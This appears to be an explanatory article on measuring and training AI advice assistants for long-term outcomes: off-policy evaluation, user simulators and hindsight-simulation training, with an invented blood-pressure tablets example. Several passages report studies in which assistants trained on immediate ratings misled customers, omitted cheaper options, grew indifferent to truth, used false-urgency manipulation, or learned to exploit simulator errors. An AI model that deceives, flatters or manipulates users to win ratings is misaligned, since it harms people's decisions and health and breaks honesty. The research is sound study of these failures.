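Another option is to compare replies by meaning. *OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) converts each reply into a list of numbers that represents its content. It then weights the old replies so that, as a group, they resemble the new ones as closely as possible, and uses the weighted replies to correct an AI judge's average score. In one test, it estimated how often people would prefer GPT-4's replies to those of other models. Its average error was 0.049 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.088 for a doubly robust estimate.

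This method assumes that the judge makes similar errors on replies with similar meanings. That assumption could easily fail for medical advice, since "stop the tablets if you feel faint" and "don't stop the tablets if you feel faint" give opposite advice in nearly the same words. The method also covers only single replies so far.

### Evaluating a few coded decisions

For advice, it is more practical to evaluate a few coded decisions than the full text. For the tablets, these could be whether the assistant urges the user to call a pharmacist and whether it asks about symptoms. Two yes-or-no decisions give only four kinds of reply, so each is likely to appear often in the logs. Landesberg and Narayan likewise think off-policy evaluation may still work for narrow choices, such as which tool an assistant uses.

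The probability that the old assistant would make each decision can still be hard to recover. To calculate it exactly, a developer would have to add up the probabilities of every possible reply that urges a call, which *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) describes as intractable for a model that can write anything. It is easier to plan ahead by having a separate program make each decision with a known probability, then having the language model write a reply that follows it.

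This also lets the developer create overlap on purpose. If the program had urged a call half the time, then 1,000 logs would carry the information of about 610 conversations with the new assistant, instead of 246. With five decisions the figure would be about 84. (The developer should randomize only between options that are both safe.)

The estimate treats all replies with the same code as interchangeable, so its accuracy is limited by the quality of the coding. It is most credible if the same language model writes the replies for both the old and new assistants, so that only the decisions change.

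In *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, Ozolcer and Bae (2025) tried this with a health coach that analyzed data from people's Apple devices. Seven students used it over several days. The logs contained 350 turns, and the students rated 280 of them from one to five stars. For each turn, Ozolcer and Bae coded two decisions by the coach: which tool to use, if any (web search, running code or email), and whether to answer concisely or in detail.

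The study compared four policies for using tools: never using them, always using them, using them according to simple rules, and using them according to the same rules adjusted for the user's health literacy, meaning their ability to find and use health information. The score combined user ratings, whether the tool worked, and a small measure of engagement. It gave more weight to ratings for users with low health literacy and to whether the tool worked for other users.

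| Policy | Combined score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Never use a tool | 0.044 | −0.045 to 0.198 |
| Always use a tool | 0.304 | 0.001 to 0.524 |
| Simple rules | 0.006 | −0.111 to 0.174 |
| Rules adjusted for literacy | 0.113 | −0.016 to 0.284 |

Always using a tool had the best estimated results on average, but the estimates differed greatly between groups. The next table shows the estimated change from never using a tool to always using one. *Self-efficacy* is confidence in one's own ability to deal with problems.

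| Users | Change in tool results and engagement | Change in satisfaction, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| High literacy, high self-efficacy | +0.575 | −0.107 |
| High literacy, low self-efficacy | +0.595 | +0.525 |
| Low literacy, low self-efficacy | +0.165 | −0.431 |
| Low literacy, high self-efficacy | −0.315 | −1.436 |

The policy with the best average would therefore have hurt people with low health literacy and high self-efficacy on both measures, perhaps because they wanted a quick answer and got a chart. But with seven people in four groups, at least one group had only one member, so these differences may reflect individuals more than types of people.

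The average is also unreliable. Before Ozolcer and Bae applied the literacy weights, always using a tool scored lower than never using one on both tool results and satisfaction, so its first place depends on how they combined the measures. The intervals are probably too narrow, because Ozolcer and Bae resampled sessions, and the 23 sessions came from only seven people. The system hadn't saved the old probabilities, so they estimated them with a statistical model that was only moderately accurate for the choice of tool.

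Ozolcer and Bae claim to estimate only the value of a decision at a single turn. Their study doesn't show what would happen if the coach followed one policy for weeks, and it measured ratings and whether tools worked, not health.

### Splitting a late outcome in two

Late outcomes are noisy, and ordinary importance weighting ignores early signs that could reduce the noise. A surrogate index uses early signs but has to assume surrogacy, that advice affects the late outcome only through them. Saito, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2024), in *Long-term Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning*, combine the approaches in a method called LOPE. It splits the expected late outcome into two parts:

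q(x, a, s) = g(x, s) + h(x, a, s)

Here x describes the user, a is the reply, and s is the early signs. The first part, g, is what the early signs predict. The second, h, is whatever remains that depends on the reply. Surrogacy is the assumption that h is zero.

LOPE weights each record by how much likelier its early signs are under the new policy, and uses a prediction model for h. The estimate is the average over the logs of

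[π₁(s | x) / π₀(s | x)] × [r − ĥ(x, a, s)] + ĥ(x, π₁)

where r is the late outcome, ĥ is the model's estimate of h, and ĥ(x, π₁) is its average under the new policy.

In the tablet example, the early sign is a refill by day 30. Under the old assistant, 58% of users refill (0.80 × 0.50 + 0.20 × 0.90), and under the new one 86% would. The weight is 0.86 / 0.58 = 1.48 for people who refill and 0.14 / 0.42 = 0.33 for everyone else. These are far less extreme than 4.5 and 0.125, and the effective sample size rises from 246 to about 757.

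Suppose again that some people who get reply B also have their dose adjusted, so that 85% of people who refill after reply B have controlled blood pressure, instead of 80%. The new assistant's true value is then 0.785. A surrogate index fitted to these logs gives 0.757, because it averages over everyone who refilled, whichever reply they got. If ĥ correctly adds 0.05 for people who refill after reply B, LOPE gives 0.744 + 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.785.

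Saito and colleagues prove that LOPE is unbiased if either surrogacy holds or ĥ correctly predicts how blood pressure differs between replies among people with the same early signs, even if its predictions of the overall level are wrong. Either way, LOPE still needs enough logged users who got each reply, and accurate weights.

In simulations that moderately violated the surrogacy assumption, LOPE's squared error was 36% lower than the doubly robust estimator's with 200 records and 71% lower than the surrogate method's with 1,000 records. When the late outcome was very noisy, LOPE picked the better of two policies about 85% of the time, compared with 79% for both importance weighting and the doubly robust estimator.

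LOPE's advantage was smaller in a test on a music-streaming service. About four million users got one of three recommendation policies for three weeks in May 2023. Saito and colleagues used plays, clicks, likes and dislikes from the first week to estimate plays in the third. The doubly robust estimator's squared errors were 9% to 15% larger than LOPE's, and the surrogate method's were 11% to 19% larger. Three weeks is a short horizon for advice, and LOPE assumes that the link between early signs and late outcomes stays the same over time.

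### New assistants that do something new

LOPE can't evaluate a kind of reply that the old assistant never gave. Later work on *short-to-long* evaluation tries to do so by running the new policy briefly, then using old records to predict its long-term effects.

*Predicting Long Term Sequential Policy Value Using Softer Surrogates* (Nam, Nie and colleagues, 2024) assumes that, given what happened to a person early on, their expected future is the same under the old and new policies. This has to hold only for the two policies being compared, and the new one may include treatments that nobody used before. For the tablets, a developer could run the new assistant for nine days and find earlier users whose first nine days looked similar.

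Nam, Nie and colleagues tested the idea on simulated HIV patients over 200 time steps. After 20 steps, their best estimator had an error of 50.6, compared with 67.8 for LOPE. These appear to be unsquared errors, although the paper calls them squared. A method that extrapolated from the low early rewards had an error of 403.8, close to the new policy's true value of 404.9, which is what an unsquared error would be if the method had predicted a value near zero. If the errors are unsquared, 50.6 is large, because the old and new policies differed in value by only 68.

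Old logs can also lead to wrong predictions if they cover too narrow a range of outcomes. *Short-Long Policy Evaluation with Novel Actions* (Nam, Chandak and Brunskill, 2024) reports a test in which a model used a battery's first five charging cycles to predict whether it would have a long or short life. The model was right 86.7% of the time when trained on 41 varied batteries, but only 26.5% of the time, much worse than guessing, when trained on just the 24 that had lasted less than 700 cycles. A second method, which learned how batteries usually change and then made a small adjustment for each new one, was right 74.6% of the time in both cases. Similarly, a developer whose logs come only from cautious assistants could misjudge the effects of a reckless one.

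### When to reject an estimate

Several checks can show that an estimate from logs is unreliable. A developer should reject it, or at least not launch an assistant because of it, in any of these cases:

1. The new assistant would often give a kind of reply that is rare or missing in the logs. A high effective sample size doesn't rule this out, as Landesberg and Narayan found.
2. The average weight is far from 1. In the example with five choices, logs that happen to contain no user who got B every time have an average weight of only about 0.41.
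3. The effective sample size is too small to detect the difference that matters, either overall or in a group that the advice might harm.
4. The method finds an "effect" on something the reply couldn't have changed, such as blood pressure before the conversation.
5. The result changes direction when the developer caps the largest weights at a different level or uses another reasonable prediction model.
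6. The method gives the wrong answer for past assistants whose results are already known from a randomized trial.

If the effective sample size is the only check that fails, the developer can evaluate a smaller change. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) recommends staying close to existing practice for this reason. If the new assistant gave reply B 40% of the time instead of 90%, the effective sample size would be 800 with one choice and about 328 with five.

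Importance weighting can leave a small effective sample even when the database is large. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, used records of 44,894 stroke patients in South Korea to evaluate a computer-generated policy for prescribing drugs that prevent blood clots. With importance weighting, the effective sample size was about 94 patients, or 0.21% of the total, so Rhee used a prediction-based method instead.

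That method appeared to show that the policy did better than doctors (p = 0.0002 in one version). The result also passed a standard check for hidden causes. But the score was based largely on patients' disability after three months, which depends heavily on how ill they were on arrival. When Rhee subtracted the part of the score that patients' initial condition predicted, the apparent benefit fell by three-quarters and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.29).

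The developer could easily run the same test for the tablets by predicting each person's day-90 blood pressure from their health before the chat, subtracting the prediction, and checking whether reply B still looks better. Rhee uses this to check an estimate, not to correct it, because the subtraction can also remove some of a real effect. According to the 2018 guidance, statistics alone can't show that the records include every cause that matters. An assistant's developer can avoid much of that uncertainty in future logs by randomizing whether the assistant urges a call and saving the probability each time.

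## Building a simulated user and checking it

Logs can't show how people would respond to a kind of advice that no assistant has given, and trying it on real people may be unsafe. A *user simulator* is a program, now usually a language model, that generates a user's replies and decisions. A developer can use one to run thousands of conversations with a new assistant before any real person uses it.

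A simulator used to test how well an assistant books flights mainly has to write believable messages. One used to estimate the effects of advice also has to predict what the person does after closing the chat, because someone can write "Thanks, I'll call the pharmacist" and never call. A *world model* then predicts the outcome of the person's action. In the tablets example, the world model is two probabilities of controlled blood pressure, 80% if the person keeps taking the tablets and 40% if they stop. A developer could estimate these from health records, so the simulator mainly has to predict how likely the person is to stop taking the tablets after each reply.

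### Prompting and training

The simplest method is to instruct an existing assistant model to play a person with a given background and goal. *AMEMGYM* (Cheng, Ru and colleagues, 2026) does this to test assistants' memory. GPT-4.1 plays someone with a written list of habits, plans and circumstances, and invented life events change the list on a fixed schedule. Human checkers rated the conversations 99.2% consistent with the list, which shows that the model follows its script but not that real people behave that way. Because the schedule is fixed, nothing the assistant writes can change the list. That is fine for a memory test, but a simulator for advice needs a user state that the assistant's reply can change.

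Assistant models prompted to play users also tend to write like assistants. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) collected 909 conversations in which people worked with one of nine models on a math problem or a document. In the math conversations, people's messages averaged 15.5 words, while GPT-4o's averaged 89.5 when it played the same people. Giving GPT-4o a profile of how each person had interacted, such as how often they asked for clarification, reduced its average to 23.5 words.

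The other method trains a model on real users' messages. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) used about 344,000 conversations between ChatGPT and its users. GPT-4o summarized what the user wanted in each one. A small model, UserLM-8b, then learned to write each user message from the summary and the conversation so far, and to output a stop signal where the real user had left. It predicted when people would leave with an F1 of 63.5%, while none of the assistants prompted to play the user got above 16%. The prompted models also didn't always stay in the user's role. When the assistant said it didn't know an answer and asked the user for it, GPT-4o, playing the user, answered its own question about 61% of the time, compared with 6% for UserLM-8b.

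Two newer systems train the simulator further. *UserLM-R1* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) has the model write out its reasoning before each message, including what the assistant is trying to achieve, what the user cares about, and how the user's trust, emotion and patience have changed. *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) adds written criticism to the usual scores. Its model, DITTO, plays a person, a judge model explains what was wrong with the attempt, and DITTO tries again with that explanation in its prompt. Training uses both attempts so that DITTO's first attempts improve and it needs no criticism later.

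### When the simulator knows how the conversation ends

Testers often want a particular kind of user, such as one who ends up frustrated. A common approach is to have a language model read each old conversation in full and label it, then train the simulator to write the user's messages given the label. Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Controllable User Simulation* that such a simulator reflects the old assistant's behavior. They call this *look-ahead bias* because even the user's first message depends on what the old assistant did later.

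In their example, an assistant can recommend one of two items. Users buy the better item 80% of the time and the worse one 20% of the time. The old assistant recommended each equally often, so half of the logged conversations end in a purchase and get the label "bought". A tester then runs a new assistant that always recommends the better item, and gives half of the simulated users the label "bought" to match the logs. Those users buy and the others leave, so the simulated success rate is 50%, while the real rate would be 80%. The simulated rate would also be 50% for an assistant that always recommended the worse item.

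The same thing would happen with the tablets. In the logs, which mostly contain reply A, 42% of users stopped taking them. If the labels record who stopped, 42% of simulated users will stop regardless of what the new assistant writes. The estimated chance of controlled blood pressure will then be 0.632 for both an assistant that always gives A and one that always gives B, when the correct values are 0.60 for A and 0.76 for B.

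A careful developer would probably notice the problem with a label like "stopped the tablets". The problem is harder to notice in labels that look like personality traits. An annotator may describe a user as "easily frustrated" when the old assistant's unhelpful answers caused the frustration. With that label, the simulated user gets angry even at a new assistant that gives perfect answers.

The error can grow as the conversation gets longer. If the label follows directly from what happened, the simulator produces a given conversation too often or too rarely by the product, over all turns, of

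P(label | conversation before the assistant's reply) / P(label | conversation including the reply)

with both chances taken from the old logs. The shopping example has only one reply that matters. For a purchase after the better recommendation, the ratio is 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625, which turns the true 80% into 50%. Each further reply that affects the outcome adds another factor.

A label's meaning also changes when the assistant changes. Suppose half of users make a simple request and half a difficult one. The old assistant succeeds with all of the simple requests and half of the difficult ones, so two-thirds of the users labeled "success" made a simple request. A stricter assistant succeeds with 50% of the simple requests and 10% of the difficult ones, which raises that share to five-sixths. But the simulator still opens with a simple request two-thirds of the time for that label.

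To correct for this, the tester would have to weight the simulated conversations by 1.25 after a simple request and 0.5 after a difficult one. These weights have a variance of 0.125, and they multiply from turn to turn like the importance weights used on old logs. If each turn adds a variance of at least η, the total after T turns is at least

(1 + η)ᵀ − 1

With η = 0.125, the value is 0.8 after five turns, 2.2 after ten and 9.5 after twenty. Tennenholtz and colleagues call this *controllability collapse*, and it happens even if the simulator has learned the labeled logs perfectly.

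### Three remedies

The first remedy is to give the simulator only facts that were fixed before the conversation, such as the person's age or original goal. For the tablets, these could include previous falls and what the person believed about the drug beforehand.

The second is to update the user's state at every turn. Before each message, the simulator writes down the user's current mood, mental effort and intention, using only the conversation so far. To simulate a difficult user, a tester can choose a starting mood and a rule for how it changes, such as losing patience quickly, without choosing the ending.

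The third is to give the simulator the instructions of the assistant it is talking to, during both training and testing. The simulator can then learn that the same label goes with different behavior under different assistants.

Tennenholtz and colleagues tested the second and third remedies on conversations about buying shoes. They trained simulators on people's conversations with nine assistants that had different styles, then tested the simulators with four other assistants. The table shows the average length of users' messages to one of those four, which was very terse, and how much the total length of users' messages varied across all four.

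| Simulator | Words per message to the terse assistant | Variance relative to real people, two turns | Variance relative to real people, six or more turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 11.7 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Label from the whole conversation | 25.4 | 1.76 | 7.19 |
| Same label, plus the assistant's instructions | 13.2 | 1.28 | 2.14 |
| State updated at each turn | 14.1 | 1.14 | 1.44 |
| Updated state, plus the assistant's instructions | 11.8 | 1.03 | 1.07 |

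The standard simulator's error grew with total length, as the theory predicts, and combining the two remedies nearly removed it. But total length is only a stand-in for the weights in the theory.

Another test shows why a tester should specify the simulated user's patience rather than how the conversation ends. When simulated users were given the label "ends frustrated", 75% to 78% became frustrated, whichever of the four assistants they talked to. When they were given a rule for low patience instead, 38.6% became frustrated with a dry, long-winded assistant and 9.8% with an empathetic one. Among real people, who were not selected for low patience, the figures were 13.4% and 8.1%.

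The remedies worked less well on general ChatGPT conversations. Updating the state brought the average length to 4.8 turns, close to the real 4.3, while simulators with a summary of the whole conversation averaged 7.4. But only 30% of the simulated users refined their requests step by step, compared with 48% of real ones. They also wrote highly detailed requests almost twice as often as people did, whereas a simulator with no label matched people in this. This wasn't a clean test of the first remedy, because the profiles of users' traits came from complete conversations.

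### Do simulated users talk like people?

In Dou and colleagues' study, profiles made simulators more concise and better at judging assistants. The rank correlation between ratings from simulated and real conversations rose from 0.61 to 0.77 for math and from 0.55 to 0.70 for documents. But the profiles came from finished conversations, so look-ahead bias could explain some of this gain. For example, a user described as often asking for clarification may have been responding to a confusing assistant.

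Naous and colleagues found that GPT-4o as the assistant scored 74.6% on math and coding tasks when GPT-4o also played the user, but 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. They consider the lower figure more realistic. However, UserLM-8b left out more of the necessary information and often added requirements that weren't in the task, and the study had no score from real people doing the same tasks.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, did make that comparison. They had 451 people and 31 simulators give the same 165 customer-service tasks to the same assistant. The assistant succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. People were less polite than the simulators, revealed less at once and complained more. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people.

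Zhou and colleagues combined conversational behavior, task success and ratings into an index from 0 to 100 of how closely simulated users match real ones. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other, the best simulator scored 76.0, and UserLM-8b scored 62.0. The assistant succeeded less often with UserLM-8b than with people, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the simulator's trouble following the instructions for complex tasks. A simulator can therefore make an assistant's job harder without being more realistic. When they prompted GPT-5-mini with a description of how real users differ from simulated ones, some of its habits became more human, but its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a set of 50 tasks.

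A good average can also hide large errors. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, chose 18 shopping tasks on which simulated users succeeded 50% of the time on average. Real users in the United States averaged 45.2%. But on tasks where simulated users succeeded 60% of the time, real users succeeded 39% of the time, and on tasks where simulated users always failed, real users succeeded 31% of the time. Part of the second gap comes from how the researchers chose the tasks, because failing all five attempts is partly bad luck.

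The simulator also matched some groups less well than others. Averaged over levels of difficulty, its success rate was off by 11.7 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English. An evaluator who looked only at the overall figure could miss that the assistant served the second group worse, with a success rate of 39.4% compared with 50.6%.

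Simulated patients should be compared with real patients. *Do LLMs Triage Like Clinicians?* (2025) chose GPT-4o to play patients because it most closely matched three physicians playing patients. Physicians know which symptoms matter, so real patients may describe their illnesses quite differently.

### Do they make the same decisions?

A model that simulates a user's conversation better won't necessarily predict the user's decisions better. DITTO scored 0.930 to GPT-5.4's 0.575 on a test of user simulation based on Naous and colleagues' work, but 0.80 to GPT-5.4's 0.87 on a test of choosing what a character in a novel would do. The second test is weak evidence of how patients decide, because a novelist made the characters' decisions.

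The best evidence here about real decisions comes from shopping. *ShopMind* (Hou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tracks a shopper's beliefs, doubts and intentions. At each step, it proposes four actions and simulates what would follow from each over the next two steps. It then chooses one that suits the shopper, using a second model trained on real shopping records to identify which actions are realistic.

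ShopMind predicted the exact next action 41% of the time in one dataset and 31% in another. A language model with only a prompt did so 6% and 7% of the time. Over whole shopping sessions, ShopMind's estimate of the share of people who bought something was off by 3.7 percentage points in the first dataset and 0.2 in the second. It is thus much better at estimating how many people will buy something than at predicting what a particular person will do next.

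A simulator can reproduce the overall share of users who make a choice and still be wrong about how different replies affect that choice. Suppose an old assistant gave replies A and B equally often, and 30% of users stopped taking their tablets. A simulator in which 30% stop after either reply would match that figure but predict no difference between A and B, even if one reply actually led more users to stop. Hou and colleagues tested whether ShopMind reproduces existing behavior, but not whether it predicts how purchases would change if the shop changed.

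UserLM-R1 was tested in 220 cases where an assistant used tactics such as false urgency to push the simulated user into a bad deal. On a measure of manipulation, where lower is better, the larger version of UserLM-R1 scored 4.5. The model it was built from scored 66.4 without written reasoning and 12.3 with it. But real people do give in to pressure, and the test doesn't measure whether the simulated user gives in about as often as they do, which a simulated user for studying advice should.

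### Too compliant or too sensible

These results suggest two likely mistakes in the tablets example. A simulator built from an agreeable assistant may do whatever the last reply suggested. Another simulator may use its medical knowledge to make safer choices than the person it is playing would. The table compares both simulators with real users, again using invented numbers.

| Users | Stop after A | Stop after B | Controlled after A | Controlled after B | Advantage of B |
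|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 50% | 10% | 0.600 | 0.760 | 0.160 |
| Too compliant | 90% | 2% | 0.440 | 0.792 | 0.352 |
| Too sensible | 8% | 4% | 0.768 | 0.784 | 0.016 |

Both simulators rank B above A, so a test that checked only the ranking would pass them. But the sensible simulator makes the choice look almost unimportant. A developer who relied on that simulator might choose A because users like A better.

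The compliant simulator exaggerates the harm from A and also fails to distinguish persuasive advice from a bare command. Suppose a curt order to keep taking the tablets irritates people so much that 30% stop. The average chance of controlled blood pressure among everyone given the order is then 0.68, below B's 0.76. The compliant simulator predicts the same compliance with the order as with B, so it gives both replies 0.792.

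### Predicting a trial in advance

The strongest check is to predict the results of a randomized trial that the simulator hasn't seen. For the tablets, the procedure would be:

1. Choose a trial whose results are not yet public. A language model may have read about a published trial during training.
2. Fix the simulator's model, instructions and simulated population, as well as the world model. Record the predictions before anyone sees the results.
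3. Build the simulated people only from what participants reported before the chat, and let them talk to the same assistants as the participants.
4. After each chat, simulate the following days and record whether the person continues, stops or calls a pharmacist. Don't infer this from their last message.
5. Compare the predicted and actual share of people who act after each reply, the difference between the replies, and the same figures in subgroups named in advance.
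6. Check the predicted blood pressure separately, so that an error in the world model can't cancel an error in the decisions.
7. See whether the simulator beats simple forecasts, such as "no difference" or "the same effect as in the last trial".

Step 5 includes each share as well as the difference because mistakes can cancel out. If half of the simulated users were too compliant and half too sensible, 49% would stop after reply A, which is almost exactly right, but only 3% would stop after reply B, instead of 10%. The subgroups should include people who can't easily reach a pharmacist, since a simulated user can always "call" one.

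The trial also has to be large enough to expose a bad simulator. With 130 people per group, a trial comparing two replies with the stopping rates of A and B would measure the difference of 40 percentage points to within about 10 points. That would be enough to reject both simulators in the table, which predict differences of 88 and 4 points, but not to reliably reject one that predicted 32. With 1,000 people per group, the margin would be under 4 points. Running the simulator more times reduces the random error in its prediction but not its bias.

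Developers can practice checking a simulator against existing trials. In the UK trial described earlier, giving GPT-4o personal details made people slightly more likely to say they had followed its advice. A developer could test whether a simulator predicts a similar small increase, though the result may already be in its training data.

If the simulator fails, the developer can use that trial to improve it, but needs a new trial for the next test. If it passes on several trials, it can screen many replies of the same general kind. Zhou and colleagues recommend then having people try a smaller set that covers easy and hard tasks of each kind, to see whether the ranking and main conclusions hold. Passing doesn't show that the simulator works for an assistant that gives a new kind of advice. It also doesn't show that the simulator is safe to train against, because training can teach the assistant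 to exploit errors that the few trials didn't reveal.

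## Training an assistant on later outcomes

A developer can use a simulated user to train an assistant as well as to test one. The simplest way is to keep ordinary training but have the rater judge each reply after learning what the user did and how it turned out.

### Hindsight simulation

Liang and colleagues call their version of this Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, or RLHS. For the tablets, one round of training would go as follows:

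1. The assistant answers the question about dizziness twice, once with reply A and once with reply B.
2. After each reply, a simulated user decides whether to stop the tablets.
3. A world model takes the decision and produces an outcome, such as uncontrolled blood pressure at day 90.
4. A rater sees both conversations and both outcomes, and chooses the better conversation.
5. Training makes replies like the chosen one more likely.

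People could do the rating, but Liang and colleagues used a large language model, Llama-3.1-70B, to simulate the user and the world and to do the rating. They tried two common methods for step 5. PPO uses a reward model, and DPO adjusts the assistant directly from the rater's choices.

To see what step 3 changes, we can write a reply's score as

P(continue | reply) × P(control | continue) + P(stop | reply) × P(control | stop)

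Good advice raises this score by changing what the person does, which is the first factor in each product. Under immediate ratings, a reply can also raise the second factor, because the rater has to guess the outcome and the reply influences that guess. Suppose reply A leaves users thinking they have a 90% chance of controlled blood pressure without the tablets. If they rate the reply by the outcome they expect, A scores 0.50 × 0.80 + 0.50 × 0.90 = 0.85, which is higher than B's 0.76. If the outcome comes from a world model that estimates the chance at 40%, A scores 0.60, which is lower than B's score.

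The argument requires that, once the user's decision is known, the predicted outcome does not depend on what the assistant said about it. Liang and colleagues meet this condition by leaving the conversation out of the world model's prompt. If the world model read the chat, it might base its prediction on reply A's claims, and A would earn 0.85 again. The argument holds even if the world model is inaccurate. If it puts the chance of control after stopping at 50% instead of 40%, it does so whatever the assistant wrote, so the assistant gains nothing by making stopping sound safer than it is.

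The simulation also has to run far enough ahead. Liang and colleagues prove that after N steps, the measured difference between two policies is within

γᴺ⁺¹(r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

of the true long-run difference, where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest rewards possible in one step. With one step per day and γ = 0.99, this margin is 92% of the largest possible difference after a week, and 40% after 90 days. A week of hindsight therefore guarantees almost nothing about blood pressure. The proof also takes the outcomes to be accurate, which a simulation can't promise.

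### What the experiments found

Liang and colleagues tested RLHS on shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice about online courses. In the shopping tests, a simulated customer needed one feature, such as 8K resolution in a television, and asked a chatbot about three options. Only the chatbot could see the options' features. The customer's true utility was −1 for buying something without the feature and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable purchase, true utility was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so the maximum was 1.

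Two small models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, served as the assistants and were trained on 10,000 comparisons in each setting. After PPO training on immediate ratings, Llama-2-7B had an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but a true utility of −0.71. With hindsight ratings instead, its satisfaction was 0.41 and its true utility was 0.18. Utility was still 0.12 when the small model also served as its own world model, which supports the claim that a fairly inaccurate world model can be good enough.

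Liang and colleagues then gave 200 people one shopping task each. Half used a version of Llama-3-8B trained on immediate ratings, and half used a version trained with RLHS. Participants rated the chatbot after the chat and again after learning whether their purchase had the required feature. Buyers could also return the item, and a return counted as regret.

| | Immediate ratings | RLHS |
|---|---|---|
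| Rating right after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

A company that looked only at the first row would have found no meaningful difference between the two models. The differences in the other rows are large, but the study was narrow. Although it had 200 participants, it used only ten shopping scenarios, and the chatbots' answers were written in advance, so people with the same scenario and model chose from the same few replies.

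Training on shopping tasks also affected honesty on other tasks. On a set of tests for made-up information, Llama-3-8B's average accuracy rose from 0.44 to 0.50 after RLHS, but fell slightly to 0.43 when the model was trained on immediate ratings instead.

### What shopping leaves untested

In a shop, whether advice was good depends on the product's features, so the world model only has to look up whether the television has 8K resolution. For the tablets, it would have to estimate how likely this particular person's blood pressure is to rise, and for someone thinking of leaving a job there may be no right answer. The customers' requirements also stayed fixed and nobody returned to the same chatbot, so the experiments didn't cover advice that changes what people want or how much they trust the assistant.

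The decisions were also easy to predict. In a separate check with ten scenarios, the simulated customer's purchases matched people's 95% of the time. It is much easier to predict the choices of someone who has been told exactly what to buy than those of someone who feels dizzy and dislikes taking tablets.

Even in the shop, hindsight training did not eliminate dishonesty by omission. When a customer asked for an affordable dishwasher with adjustable racks, the RLHS model mentioned only a $950 machine, although another with adjustable racks cost $770. The purchase met the requirement, so the customer had nothing to regret, and the true utility was still 0.81. Liang and colleagues attribute this failure to partial hindsight, in which the rater doesn't learn about the options the customer didn't buy. An assistant could similarly persuade the person with the tablets to put up with the dizziness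 without mentioning that a pharmacist might arrange a lower dose, and the blood pressure reading at day 90 would still look fine.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) extends these results but does not replicate them, because it tested models that Liang and colleagues had already trained. It reports that training on immediate ratings made the models more indifferent to the truth. There still seems to be no independent study of RLHS with people who have real problems.

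### Other ways to reward what happens later

RLHS is one of several ways to make later consequences count in training.

| Method | How it would score a reply about the tablets | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Real delayed outcome | By the cuff reading at day 90 | Harm that the reading doesn't show |
| Simulated continuation | By how the rest of the conversation goes | Everything after the chat |
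| Outcome-informed rubric | By a checklist based on what helped earlier users | Replies that meet the checklist without helping |
| Far-sighted approval | By an expert's forecast of what the reply will lead to | Good advice that the expert doesn't understand |

Training on **real delayed outcomes** avoids the errors of a simulation, but it is slow. If each round had to wait 90 days for results from the latest version, 20 rounds would take about five years. The assistant would also have to try uncertain replies on real patients. Anderson and colleagues point out that feedback becomes sparser and noisier as the horizon grows, so training shifts toward whatever signal is plentiful. One blood pressure reading might come after 50 conversations without showing which of them mattered.

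Some systems learn from real consequences that arrive almost at once. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) uses the user's next message or the output of a software tool. A second model decides whether this reveals something that would have improved the previous response and, if so, writes a hint. *Trajectory-Relative Hindsight Distillation for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) scores the same recorded response twice, once as usual and once given its immediate result. In one example, the result is that the agent now holds an apple it was supposed to fetch. These methods suit tasks in which each step quickly shows whether it worked. They are less suited to advice with delayed effects, because the next message from someone who has just stopped taking their tablets may report only that the dizziness has gone, before any harm from stopping appears.

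**Simulated continuations** look further into the conversation. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, score a response by the average result of several simulated ways the chat could continue:

task success − min(λ × length, 1) + a judge's rating of the interaction

Here λ sets how strongly the score penalizes long conversations. A clarifying question can earn a high score because it leads to a better document ten minutes later. The trained models' task scores were on average 18.5% higher than those of a model that was only instructed to be proactive. This gain is relative; for example, the best accuracy on math problems rose from 12.5% to 16.5%. In a study with 201 people writing documents, satisfaction rose by 17.6% and the time needed fell by 10.4%. The end of the chat is often close to the end of the task when someone is writing a document, but in the tablets case the chat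 ends when the person has only promised to call the pharmacist.

Training of this kind has had some success in medicine. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) trained a model on simulated interviews with psychiatric patients, and its gains held when psychiatrists played the patients. In 256 cases designed to provoke unsafe behavior, training more than halved the rate at which the model underestimated how urgently a patient needed care. The trained model still failed in some cases where patients hid an acute risk behind harmless complaints. These results concern the quality of the interviews, not what happened to patients afterward.

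**Outcome-informed rubrics** score replies using what is known about which replies lead to better outcomes. If past trials showed that more people call a pharmacist when the reply offers to help them prepare for the call, the rubric could give points for such an offer. *SycoEval-EM* (2026) describes the danger that training for satisfaction favors breaking clinical guidelines when patients want something the evidence doesn't support. A rubric based on medical evidence could counter this danger.

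*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) used a milder version of the idea. Its AI judges scored whole conversations and were given the user's underlying goal, which the assistant had to work out. A judge with this information can penalize a reply that answers the literal question without serving the user's goal, but it still has to guess what the user did next.

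**Far-sighted approval** differs from RLHS in that the overseer must judge a step without seeing what it led to. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) train a model to maximize only the reward for its current step, but let the overseer include in that reward a forecast of how useful the step will be later. In the tablets example, a pharmacist could give reply A a low reward because people who read it will probably stop taking them.

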